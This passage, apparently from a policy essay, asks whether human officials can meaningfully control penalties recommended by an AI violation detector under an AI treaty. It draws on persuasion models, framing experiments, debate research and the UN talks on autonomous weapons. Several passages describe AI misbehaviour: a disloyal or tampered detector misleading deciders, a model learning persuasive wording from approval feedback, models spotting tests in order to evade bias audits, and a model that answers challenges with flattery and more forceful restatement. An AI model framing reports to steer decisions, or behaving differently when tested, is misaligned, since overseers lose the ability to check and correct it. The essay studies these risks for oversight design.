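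The treaty body would need its own list of sites and a method of random selection that both states trusted. For example, each government could choose a secret number and send the other a hash of it, the type of digital fingerprint that the sealed auditor uses. They would then reveal the numbers and add them to select a site. Neither government could control the result alone or change its number after seeing the other's. The inspectors would also have to arrive before anyone at the chosen site could hide the evidence.

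A random sample also covers only the sites on the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared data centres with satellite and infrared images, information from equipment suppliers, news reports and social media. These sources can add sites to the list without relying on the detector, but the rule of three gives no upper bound on violations at sites that nobody has found.

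States may restrict the sample further to protect their secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspections were an obstacle to arms control agreements during the Cold War. It recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters, perhaps by examining randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. This would be a useful check on the equipment, but it would not cover smaller sites, and a detector can miss violations even if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

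The inspectors must also be able to recognise a violation without the detector's help. If they recognise only half of the violations they encounter, the chance that they find nothing in 300 checks in State B rises from 3.5% to 19%. If they recognise one in ten, it rises to 72%. If they rely on the detector to judge each site, they will probably find nothing, because the detector has already passed every site in the sample. A second AI system would help only if it could recognise violations that the first one missed. The sealed auditor has the same limitation, since a machine judges the content.

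Inspectors might also look less carefully at a site if they knew the detector had found nothing wrong there. To prevent this, the treaty body could mix flagged and unflagged sites without telling the inspectors which were which. Farahat took a similar precaution by hiding salaries from the people who checked the job labels. When a reader could see the salaries, judgments about which jobs were remote varied with pay about three times as steeply as when salaries were hidden, although he considers this evidence only suggestive.

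Farahat had an AI assistant read the audited advertisements first, but he made or reconciled every final judgment himself. He could do this because anyone can tell from a job advertisement whether the job is remote. Determining whether a data centre has trained a forbidden model would take far more expertise and access. A treaty body would need inspectors who could make that judgment without the detector, at least at a few hundred sites.

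## Control through the way a report is framed

Even a detector that flagged every violation and raised no false alarms could influence the penalties, because it writes the case descriptions that the deciders read. The objection's third premise is that this gives the detector control over their decisions. Two economists used an imaginary trial to show that careful reasoning would not remove all of that control.

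### A truthful prosecutor and a rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask expert witnesses, but must report the full result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works and what the prosecutor wants.

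Without an investigation, she acquits everyone, because 30% is below her threshold. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate one that gives a result of "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent people then get that result. The probability of guilt after a "guilty" result is:

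0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

This just reaches the judge's threshold, and in the model she convicts when convicting and acquitting are equally good. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

She reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't increase the number of verdicts she gets right. She convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right 70 times, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

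The prosecutor can't get more than 60%. If a share *p* of all defendants is guilty, and the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, then:

share convicted ≤ *p*/*t*

A judge who considered a wrongful conviction four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would convict only when at least 80% sure of guilt. The prosecutor could then get convictions in up to 37.5% of cases, even though only 30% of defendants are guilty. Robertson found that the prosecutor benefits even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion.

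A detector could have the same kind of influence through its threshold for calling something a violation. Suppose it examines 60 suspicious sites and calculates a 75% chance of a violation at 20 of them and a 45% chance at the other 40. Deciders who act when the probability is above 50% would act against 20 sites if they saw these figures. If the detector instead labelled all 60 "probable violations", the same deciders would act against every one, because the average probability is 55%. About 22 of the 40 additional sites would be innocent. Even deciders who knew exactly what the label meant could not separate the strong cases from the weak ones.

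In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose merging an AI system's predictions into fewer categories, with cut-off points chosen to compensate for people's biases. This can improve decisions without deceiving anyone. But someone who wanted more penalties, or fewer, could choose the cut-off points with that aim.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor never needs to provide more than a recommendation. The prosecutor can replace any investigation with an equally effective one that returns only "convict" or "acquit", and the judge always follows the result. A bare verdict from a sealed auditor could therefore steer rational deciders as effectively as a long report.

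In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye tested the model in a laboratory and found strong support for it. Participants playing the prosecutor used noisy signals, and those playing the judge followed those signals.

### When the judge has another source

The prosecutor in the model controls all the evidence but can't hide or alter what the investigation finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he could not gain more under any other rules of communication, even if he were allowed to lie, because a judge who understood his aims would discount claims he was free to invent. Deciders who wrongly believed that a disloyal detector was loyal would not discount its reports, so it could mislead them further.

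*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a case in between, in which an institution sometimes issues its official report and sometimes secretly issues whatever message a political leader wants. In the trial example, someone might secretly replace one result in ten with "guilty". If the prosecutor kept his original investigation, only 47% of the defendants reported guilty would be guilty, and a judge who knew about the tampering would stop convicting. But the prosecutor could get 60% of defendants convicted again by making the rest of the results slightly more accurate. So even a known risk of tampering need not reduce this kind of influence.

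The prosecutor needs to know how much evidence the judge requires. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them. A detector that could track which of its reports led to penalties would have more to learn from than this prosecutor.

The judge's best protection is evidence that the prosecutor does not control. Suppose her own investigators interview witnesses in every case, and the interviews point to guilt for 80% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones. With the interviews alone, she would be right in 87 of 100 cases. A prosecutor who knew about the interviews would change his investigation so that some defendants looked guilty enough to convict whatever the witnesses said. He could get at most about 40 convictions instead of 60, and about 11 of the people convicted would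 be innocent instead of 30.

The judge would still be right in 87 of 100 cases, as often as with the interviews alone, so all of the improvement comes from her own source. For a treaty body, the closest equivalent would be inspectors who could judge a site without the detector. Random audits would also need such inspectors.

### Wording that changes the choice

A report can also change real people's decisions through wording that adds no information. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program.

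Another 155 students read descriptions of the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the first program, whose outcome was certain. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people often avoid risks when thinking about gains and take risks when thinking about losses.

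A report on six suspected training projects could likewise describe a negotiated settlement as stopping two of them or as letting four continue. If officials react as the students did, the second description would make them more willing to gamble on sanctions that might stop all six or none.

How a report groups decisions matters too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two choices to consider together:

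- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most participants (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better in either case. When the researchers showed the combined totals to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. A treaty body that handles one report at a time could likewise end up with a set of penalties that it would reject if it considered them together.

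These experiments were short questionnaires, mostly about imaginary choices. Officials with weeks to discuss a case might notice that two descriptions were equivalent. But Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal when they gave the disease problem to university faculty and physicians, so general expertise does little to protect against framing.

### One incident in two accurate reports

The following incident is invented. An agreement limits each training run to 10 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The detector estimates that a company's run used 10.4 million, with a 95% range from 9.7 million to 11.1 million. One accurate report might read:

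> The company probably broke the agreement. There is an 87% chance that its training run exceeded the limit. The company installed 400 additional chips two weeks before the run began, and this is the third report about the company this year. The recommended action is to suspend training at the site for 30 days.

Another accurate report might read:

> The training run was close to the limit. There is a 95% chance that any excess was less than 10%. A crash on the ninth day forced the company to repeat about 0.5 million chip-hours of work, which is more than the estimated excess. Investigators cleared the company after both earlier reports this year. The recommended action is to request the site's logs and check the estimate.

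An official who saw only the first report would have good reason to suspend training, while one who saw only the second would probably ask for the logs. The reports differ in every part where framing is possible.

| Part of the report | Report recommending suspension | Report recommending a check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Any excess matters | The size of the excess matters |
| Confidence figure | 87% chance of exceeding the limit | 95% chance that any excess is under 10% |
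| Comparison | Two earlier reports | Two earlier clearances |
| Order | Begins with the probable breach | Begins with how close the run was to the limit |
| Narrative | The company was expanding | The company had an accident |
| Recommended action | A 30-day suspension | A request for logs |

Some of these differences are only in the wording. An 87% chance of breaking the limit is the same as a 13% chance of keeping to it, and an official can convert one into the other. But the report that recommends suspension leaves out the crash and the clearances, and the other leaves out the new chips. An official can't recover those facts from the report alone and would need the detector's file or another source.

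Report writers can also mislead by giving context that seems useful but omits a key fact. Suppose a report is accurately described as the third on a company this year. This suggests a habit of cheating if the writer doesn't mention that investigators found nothing wrong the first two times. If the detector raised those false alarms, its past mistakes make the company look worse.

A treaty could standardise several parts of the report. For example, it could require the detector to give the estimated excess and its range in a fixed format, and to list the outcome of every earlier report. Rules for the narrative would be harder to write, because an explanation has to fit the facts of the case.

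### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

In a 2024 field experiment, showing people an AI's explanations seems to have made them more likely to follow its recommendations, even though this might be expected to help them catch its mistakes. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes the experiment, in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated proposals for early-stage innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and some also saw its written reasons.

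*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports that screeners with AI assistance rejected more proposals, especially on subjective criteria. The written reasons significantly influenced subjective judgments at every level of expertise. A later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions about 48 innovations. With AI assistance, screeners' decisions were 19% more likely to match the AI's recommendation. Lane and colleagues attribute this effect partly to the persuasiveness of the narrative, and warn that explanations may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

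APH Networks' 2026 article *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* covers a newer analysis of how reviewers respond to incorrect AI recommendations. Reviewers were more inclined to follow an incorrect recommendation when it came with an explanation, and they made better decisions when they saw the recommendation without one.

This experiment is closer to a treaty body's work than most, because experienced people were judging real proposals. But the researchers counted a recommendation as wrong when it differed from human experts' decision, according to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Experts can misjudge new ideas, so some of the "wrong" recommendations may have been right. The experiment is also stronger evidence about subjective judgments, such as how serious a breach is, than about whether a run exceeded a numerical limit.

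The Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites a 2021 study in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was correct. An explanation can make people feel they understand a case when they have only read about it.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness made people's AI-assisted decisions fairer. The researchers wrote the recommendations and explanations themselves to control the bias in each one. They acknowledge that this limits what the results can show about a real AI system, particularly its ability to persuade.

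The evidence from medicine is mixed, even within a single study. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists used AI to find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They rated their own confidence at 9.1 on average with explanations and 7.8 without. One participant said the explanations made them look more closely. Another said the work went faster because "you can rely very much on the AI having marked everything important". A specialist who relies on the AI this way is likely to make omission errors.

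The effort of checking may explain some of these differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people could make fewer mistakes if an explanation took less effort to engage with or if engaging with it brought a larger benefit. An explanation that points an official to three lines of a site's log makes checking easier, provided the official can open the log, while a persuasive paragraph about the company's probable motives gives the official nothing to check.

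Some people prefer not to see the reasons for an AI system's judgment. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as lending officers for real $10,000 loan requests. They often chose not to learn why an AI system had flagged a borrower as risky, even though the explanation could have revealed whether race or gender influenced the result. They made this choice most often when their bonuses depended on repayment. An official whose government would benefit from sanctions on a rival might be just as reluctant to learn why a detector flagged that rival.

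### Human advisers frame cases too

Human advisers also have to choose what to put first and what to leave out. For example, NSA staff left out most of the evidence against a second attack in their reports on the Gulf of Tonkin. AI writing is not necessarily more persuasive than human writing, either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence. If human inspectors would frame each case as strongly as a detector does, framing might not seem to count against the detector.

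A detector differs from human advisers mainly because a single detector would describe every case to every decider. Suppose 25 human advisers each prepare one case against the same country, and each one's framing typically moves the penalty by two months, as often up as down. Most of these errors cancel out, so the average penalty is typically off by only about 0.4 months (2/√25). If one detector frames all 25 cases and adds two months each time, the average penalty is off by the full two months. The advantage of human advisers depends on their having different leanings, so it would be much smaller if they all came from the same ministry or had read the same newspaper stories.

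A detector could also learn which wording makes officials more likely to approve its reports. To detect reliably that one version of a sentence raises approval from 50% to 55%, it would need to use each version in about 1,600 reports. A human adviser might not write that many in a career, but a system monitoring thousands of sites could. Developers could cause this unintentionally if they trained the detector partly on whether officials accepted its reports, because that training would favour persuasive wording as well as accuracy.

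Questioning the detector might make matters worse. The website State of AI summarises a field study of more than 70 management consultants, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in February 2026. When consultants checked a language model's answer and challenged it, the model restated the flawed answer more forcefully instead of revising it, and added flattery and unrequested comparisons. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". An official who received a fixed written report would avoid this pressure but could not ask about a gap in the evidence.

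Auditors could check a detector's framing for bias by giving it the same case many times, changing only the country's name, and comparing the reports. If it recommended suspension for one country and a request for logs for another, they would have direct evidence of bias. A human adviser would be harder to test this way because they would remember the case. The test is less reliable against a disloyal detector, since Bengio and colleagues note that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

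### Whether an opposing advocate cancels the effect

Courts deal with one-sided presentation by letting the other side reply. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) give their imaginary trial a defence attorney who wants as many acquittals as possible. The judge then learns the truth about every defendant.

This happens because any uncertainty gives one of the attorneys a reason to investigate further. If the judge is about to convict 60 people, half of them innocent, the defence attorney gains by running a test that identifies the innocent ones. If she is about to acquit a group that includes some guilty people, the prosecutor gains by identifying them. Neither attorney can hide what the other reveals, so the investigation continues until the judge knows who is guilty and who is innocent.

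The result depends on both attorneys being able to run any investigation at no cost and wanting opposite outcomes. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example where the attorneys' interests partly coincide. A terrorist has confessed, and the only question is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or through torture. Each attorney wants to win, but neither wants terrorist organisations to learn about the CIA's methods.

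In one numerical example from the model, the attorneys may stop when the judge is either 25% or 75% sure that the confession was legal. If she started at 30%, she would be right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she had heard nothing. Two rival governments might similarly argue over a violation while both avoiding evidence that would reveal what their models can do or how they spy on each other.

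Even without shared secrets, an opposing advocate does not always help. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that competition can increase or reduce the information revealed, depending on the investigations available to each side. An advocate for the accused country who could read only the detector's report might point out weak reasoning, but could not show that the detector had left out the crash. In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, however, two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender.

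AI researchers have tested a similar idea called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model judges between them. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise systems more capable than they are. It is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which debate beat consultancy when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. In one of these experiments, more capable consultants made the judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often.

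Recchia and colleagues ran a test that is more relevant to a treaty, whose detector would probably be right much more than half the time. They gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language, each with two possible answers. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually right. The model's own answer was correct for three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers.

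Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. Always accepting the model's answer would have given 75%. But the arguments made participants less deferential to the model. Those who read them multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about three on average, compared with about five for the others. Participants who read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

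Whether an advocate helps depends on how often the detector errs. Suppose an advocate leads deciders to reject 50% of wrong reports instead of 20%, but also 6% of right reports instead of 2%. If 25 of every 100 reports are wrong, deciders make 7.5 more correct decisions about wrong reports and 3 fewer about right ones. If only five are wrong, they gain 1.5 correct decisions and lose 3.8. The advocate would then help only if acting on a wrong report were considerably more harmful than ignoring a right one.

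In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could correct the AI through their own research. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The participants first read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. After their research, they were more confident in its answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer were about as accurate, at 73%.

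Officials who hear an advocate after the detector has reported would likewise already know the detector's answer. This weakens the courtroom comparison, because a jury hears both sides before anyone announces a verdict. It also suggests that the order of the arguments matters, and that officials who looked for more evidence on their own might only become more confident in the report.

A treaty body might consider using a second AI system as the advocate. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. False warnings that a safety check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. But false assurances that a check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points.

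An AI advocate with the same habit would challenge a detector's false alarms but tend to accept its assurances that a site was clean. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having one model verify each note separately raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the assurances were false, but a second model showed a smaller gain that was not statistically significant.

Giving the accused country its own advocate would leave a similar gap. The advocate would want to expose false alarms but would have no reason to mention a violation that the detector had missed or played down. Someone with the opposite interest, such as a rival government, would have to point out those violations, and would need access to evidence that the accused country has good reason to keep secret.

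## Meaningful human control and tests of who decided

A detector can shape penalties through what it reports and how it describes each case, so a human signature on a penalty does not show who decided it. Diplomats have argued since 2013 about the same problem with weapons that choose their own targets. Many want *meaningful human control*, or control that is informed and effective rather than nominal. Courts and legislators face a similar question when a bank or an employer acts on a computer's score.

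### The fire button

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control but had not explained what counted as control. The group wanted international law to require meaningful human control over each individual attack.

It later explained the idea through two cases that nearly everyone would reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button when a computer signals to, without understanding the situation. The objection to human enforcement is that the person may be a rubber stamp like this, and "meaningful human control" has excluded that case almost from the start.

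In a 2016 paper, Richard Moyes of Article 36 listed what meaningful human control over weapons would need. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and someone should be accountable for the result. The user should have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, and enough time to judge and intervene. An official who receives a signed verdict from a sealed auditor has almost none of this information, even if they have weeks to consider the verdict.

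### What a person needs to know

Michael Horowitz, who later tested 9,000 people on aircraft identification, wrote an influential account with Paul Scharre in 2015. Their *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* has three elements:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
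- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that control is effective.

Horowitz and Scharre also considered how people control existing weapons, to avoid setting a standard that widely accepted weapons would fail. A test for treaty enforcement needs the same caution. Ministers often impose sanctions because of an intelligence assessment that they cannot check themselves. If a treaty official who relies on a detector fails the test for lack of information, many of those ministers fail it too. Relying on a detector may still be worse, because a minister can question the analysts behind an assessment.

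The three elements describe the operator and the weapon on the day of the attack. They don't cover how a case reached the operator. An official could meet all three for every report about State A and never learn that the detector had missed half the violations in State B.

### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey ranked control by how much of the work the person does. His scheme runs from a first level, where a human deliberates, to a fifth, where a machine selects and attacks a target alone. Violation reports can fit at any level, depending on what the treaty allows the detector to do.

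| Level | Weapons | Equivalent under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Inspectors investigate sites they chose themselves, and officials decide |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | The detector lists suspicious sites and officials choose which to pursue |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack | The detector reports a violation with a recommended penalty, and officials approve or reject it |
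| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto the attack | The penalty takes effect unless officials object within two days |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a human | The detector cuts off the site's power |

Sharkey accepted the first level. He thought the second could be acceptable if the person had time to deliberate and could reject every target on the list. He was wary of ranked lists because people tend to choose the top option. He rejected the third level because of automation bias, and the fourth because a short time limit would make that bias worse.

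Human enforcement on a detector's reports would normally be at level 3 of Sharkey's ranking, which he considered unacceptable. His objection is weaker for treaties than the ranking suggests. The call screeners in Allegheny County also responded to a program's recommendation, but access to the county's records helped them overrule wrong scores. So a level 3 system with good access to evidence may leave more of the decision with people than a level 2 system in which officials choose among sites they know nothing about.

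Moving up the scale also takes more staff time. In the earlier example, the detector examined 100,000 computing jobs and sent 1,089 reports. If careful deliberation takes two hours per case, one official would need about 14 months of full-time work to review the reports. Level 1 control over all 100,000 jobs would need more than 100 officials for a year. A treaty body might therefore reserve level 1, the only level that takes the selection of cases away from the detector, for a random sample of jobs.

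### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account in 2018 that doesn't require a person to approve each action. They adapted it from a theory of moral responsibility, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons in the right way. Meaningful human control has two conditions:

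- *Tracking*: the whole system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on how the outcome would change if the facts were different. If a site in State A begins to break the rules, its chance of a penalty rises from zero to 90%. In State B it rises only to 45%, although the parties have the same reasons to punish violations in both. The system therefore tracks their reasons less well in State B, even if officials handle every report carefully.

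Human review improves tracking only if officials reject false reports more often than true ones. Suppose a detector flags 90% of violating sites and 1% of innocent ones. If officials reject half of the false reports and none of the true ones, an innocent site's risk of a penalty falls from 1% to 0.5%, while a violating site's risk stays at 90%.

A disloyal detector fails the tracking condition more seriously, because it responds to the reasons of whoever tampered with it. Even a loyal detector cannot fully track the reasons of both a country under suspicion and its rival, because they disagree about which mistakes are worse. The parties would have to agree beforehand how much weight each mistake should carry, and tracking would then mean responding to that agreement.

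The tracing condition may be harder to satisfy than it looks, because each person involved might have only part of what it requires. The diplomats on a treaty body might understand what a penalty would do to a country but know little about how the detector fails, while the detector's engineers might know how it fails but have no say over penalties.

The account separates meaningful control from human review of each report, which the proposal for human enforcement treats as the same thing. On this account, a well-designed system could be under meaningful control even if nobody reviewed individual reports, and adding a reviewer does not create control. Critics may find the first conclusion too permissive, since it lets a government claim control because its engineers once made good choices, even if no official has considered the case of the country it is about to punish.

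### Is the phrase too vague?

The law professor Rebecca Crootof observed in 2016 that meaningful human control had broad support, but there was no consensus on what it required. She saw some advantage in an imprecise standard for a changing technology, and argued that existing protections in the law of war should set a minimum. Vagueness would cause more trouble in a treaty that people had to enforce, because a country facing a penalty could always argue that the officials' control had not been meaningful, and its rival could always dispute this.

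The United States objected more to the word "control" than to "meaningful". The Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the United Nations, US officials pointed out that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, by reflexively approving each strike the weapon recommended.

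This is a good argument against treating control as a matter of pressing buttons. But "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and the directive does not require a person to approve each target. A judgment that a commander made hours earlier, when activating the weapon, could count as the appropriate level. A treaty with the same wording would allow officials to approve a rule for penalties once and then apply it automatically.

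Another objection is that human control defeats the purpose of an autonomous system. Singapore's delegate argued this at UN talks in Geneva in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, automatic transcript. The delegate was responding to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore thought this implied constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

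The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, offered a way around this. Its delegate told the same meeting that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The delegate said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

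That distinction suits a detector quite well. Nobody could redo its reading of 100,000 computing jobs, and a detector that people had to supervise job by job would be pointless. People could still control the effects of its reports by limiting the penalties, for example to a 30-day suspension, but this would not address violations the detector missed.

### The UN's wording in 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Their expert group worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. In the December 2025 version (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), the group provisionally agreed on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By July 2026 the requirement was in paragraph 36 of a draft report, with four specific measures under it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental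 Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep that detail and argued that human control could not be meaningful without requirements for testing and predictability.

At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead. Israel welcomed the change. Its delegate said that people could easily read the older phrase as requiring continuing human control over a weapon's operation, but that people can also exercise judgment when they design the system, set its limits and decide to activate it. The British delegate also supported the new word order, and said human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed to comply with the law.

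Greece, Canada and Panama preferred the original but said they could accept the new one. Greece did so because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that a reference to humans exercising control "directly or indirectly" could make their involvement "merely remote or procedural".

Under a treaty on AI, the same change of word order might decide whether officials have to consider each case. "Human control" over penalties suggests that a person can stop each one. "Control" alone could include a confidence threshold in the detector's software that officials approved two years earlier and have not looked at since. Such a threshold may well be useful, but it doesn't assure an accused country that anyone considered its circumstances.

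The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a meeting the following week, the chair called the agreed elements a "monumental result", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its form. Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the adoption, Turkey had said for the record that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control.

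So states with very different views accepted the same words. This may be enough for a statement of principle, but an enforcement body would have to apply the words to an actual penalty, and the disagreement would then return.

### When a human approval takes a weapon outside the rules

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It leaves open how much a person must do to count as intervening. If pressing a button is enough, a weapon could fall outside the definition because its operator gave the kind of empty approval that Article 36 wanted to rule out.

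The chair narrowed this gap by recording that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count even while its crew approves each shot, because it also has an automatic mode. Software that only produces names or coordinates is a harder case. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording might cover parts of a wider network, including an analytical program whose output feeds a weapon, because they could contribute to an attack. He is not sure that states intended this.

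In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch wrote that the report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The convention's members met in November to decide whether to start negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

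Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the text weakened during the last night. A proposal for a protocol became one for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold works for an organisation that advocates for international law and plainly wanted a treaty, but the outcome he reports matches ABC News's account. The ICRC (2026) also regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate.

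The consensus rule that let Russia block the word "negotiate" could also block enforcement. If every member of a treaty body had to approve a penalty, a country flagged by the detector, or one of its allies, could stop any action against it. Humans would have real control over the decision, but the veto would protect guilty countries as reliably as innocent ones.

### Systems that only advise

A violation detector is more like a decision-support system than a weapon, because it informs people who formally make the decision. Daniele Amoroso, Diego Mauri and Guglielmo Tamburrini have extended the debate on human control to decision-support systems, as has the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). This matters because a rule that only forbids weapons from attacking on their own would not have applied to the use of Lavender or to the Minab strike, since people approved the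 targets. Accounts of Lavender are disputed, and it is unclear what part software played in the Minab strike.

In a 2020 paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three roles. As a *fail-safe actor*, the person prevents a malfunction from becoming a disaster. As an *accountability attractor*, the person can answer for a violation of the law. As a *moral agency enactor*, the person ensures that a human being, not a machine, makes decisions about other people's lives.

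The fail-safe role, which depends on people rejecting wrong reports, applies directly to treaty enforcement and is the one role that experiments can test. Accountability also applies, although governments and committees would usually answer for a penalty together. The moral role is weaker, because suspending a data centre does not kill anyone, and many people who would object to a machine choosing whom to kill might accept one that issued fines. A penalty could still seriously harm people who broke no rule, such as the staff of a company that loses its computing power.

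An official who has a signed verdict and no other evidence can't prevent errors but can still take the blame for them.

### Blaming a person who had no real control

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

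One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. The operators made serious mistakes, partly because the panel was misleading, and early accounts focused on the operators.

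A less clear-cut case is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, that the software had failed to identify Herzberg correctly, and that Uber had set the car's original emergency braking to turn off when the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A driver watching the road might have braked in time, but Uber had given one person the dull job of watching for rare errors, which people do badly.

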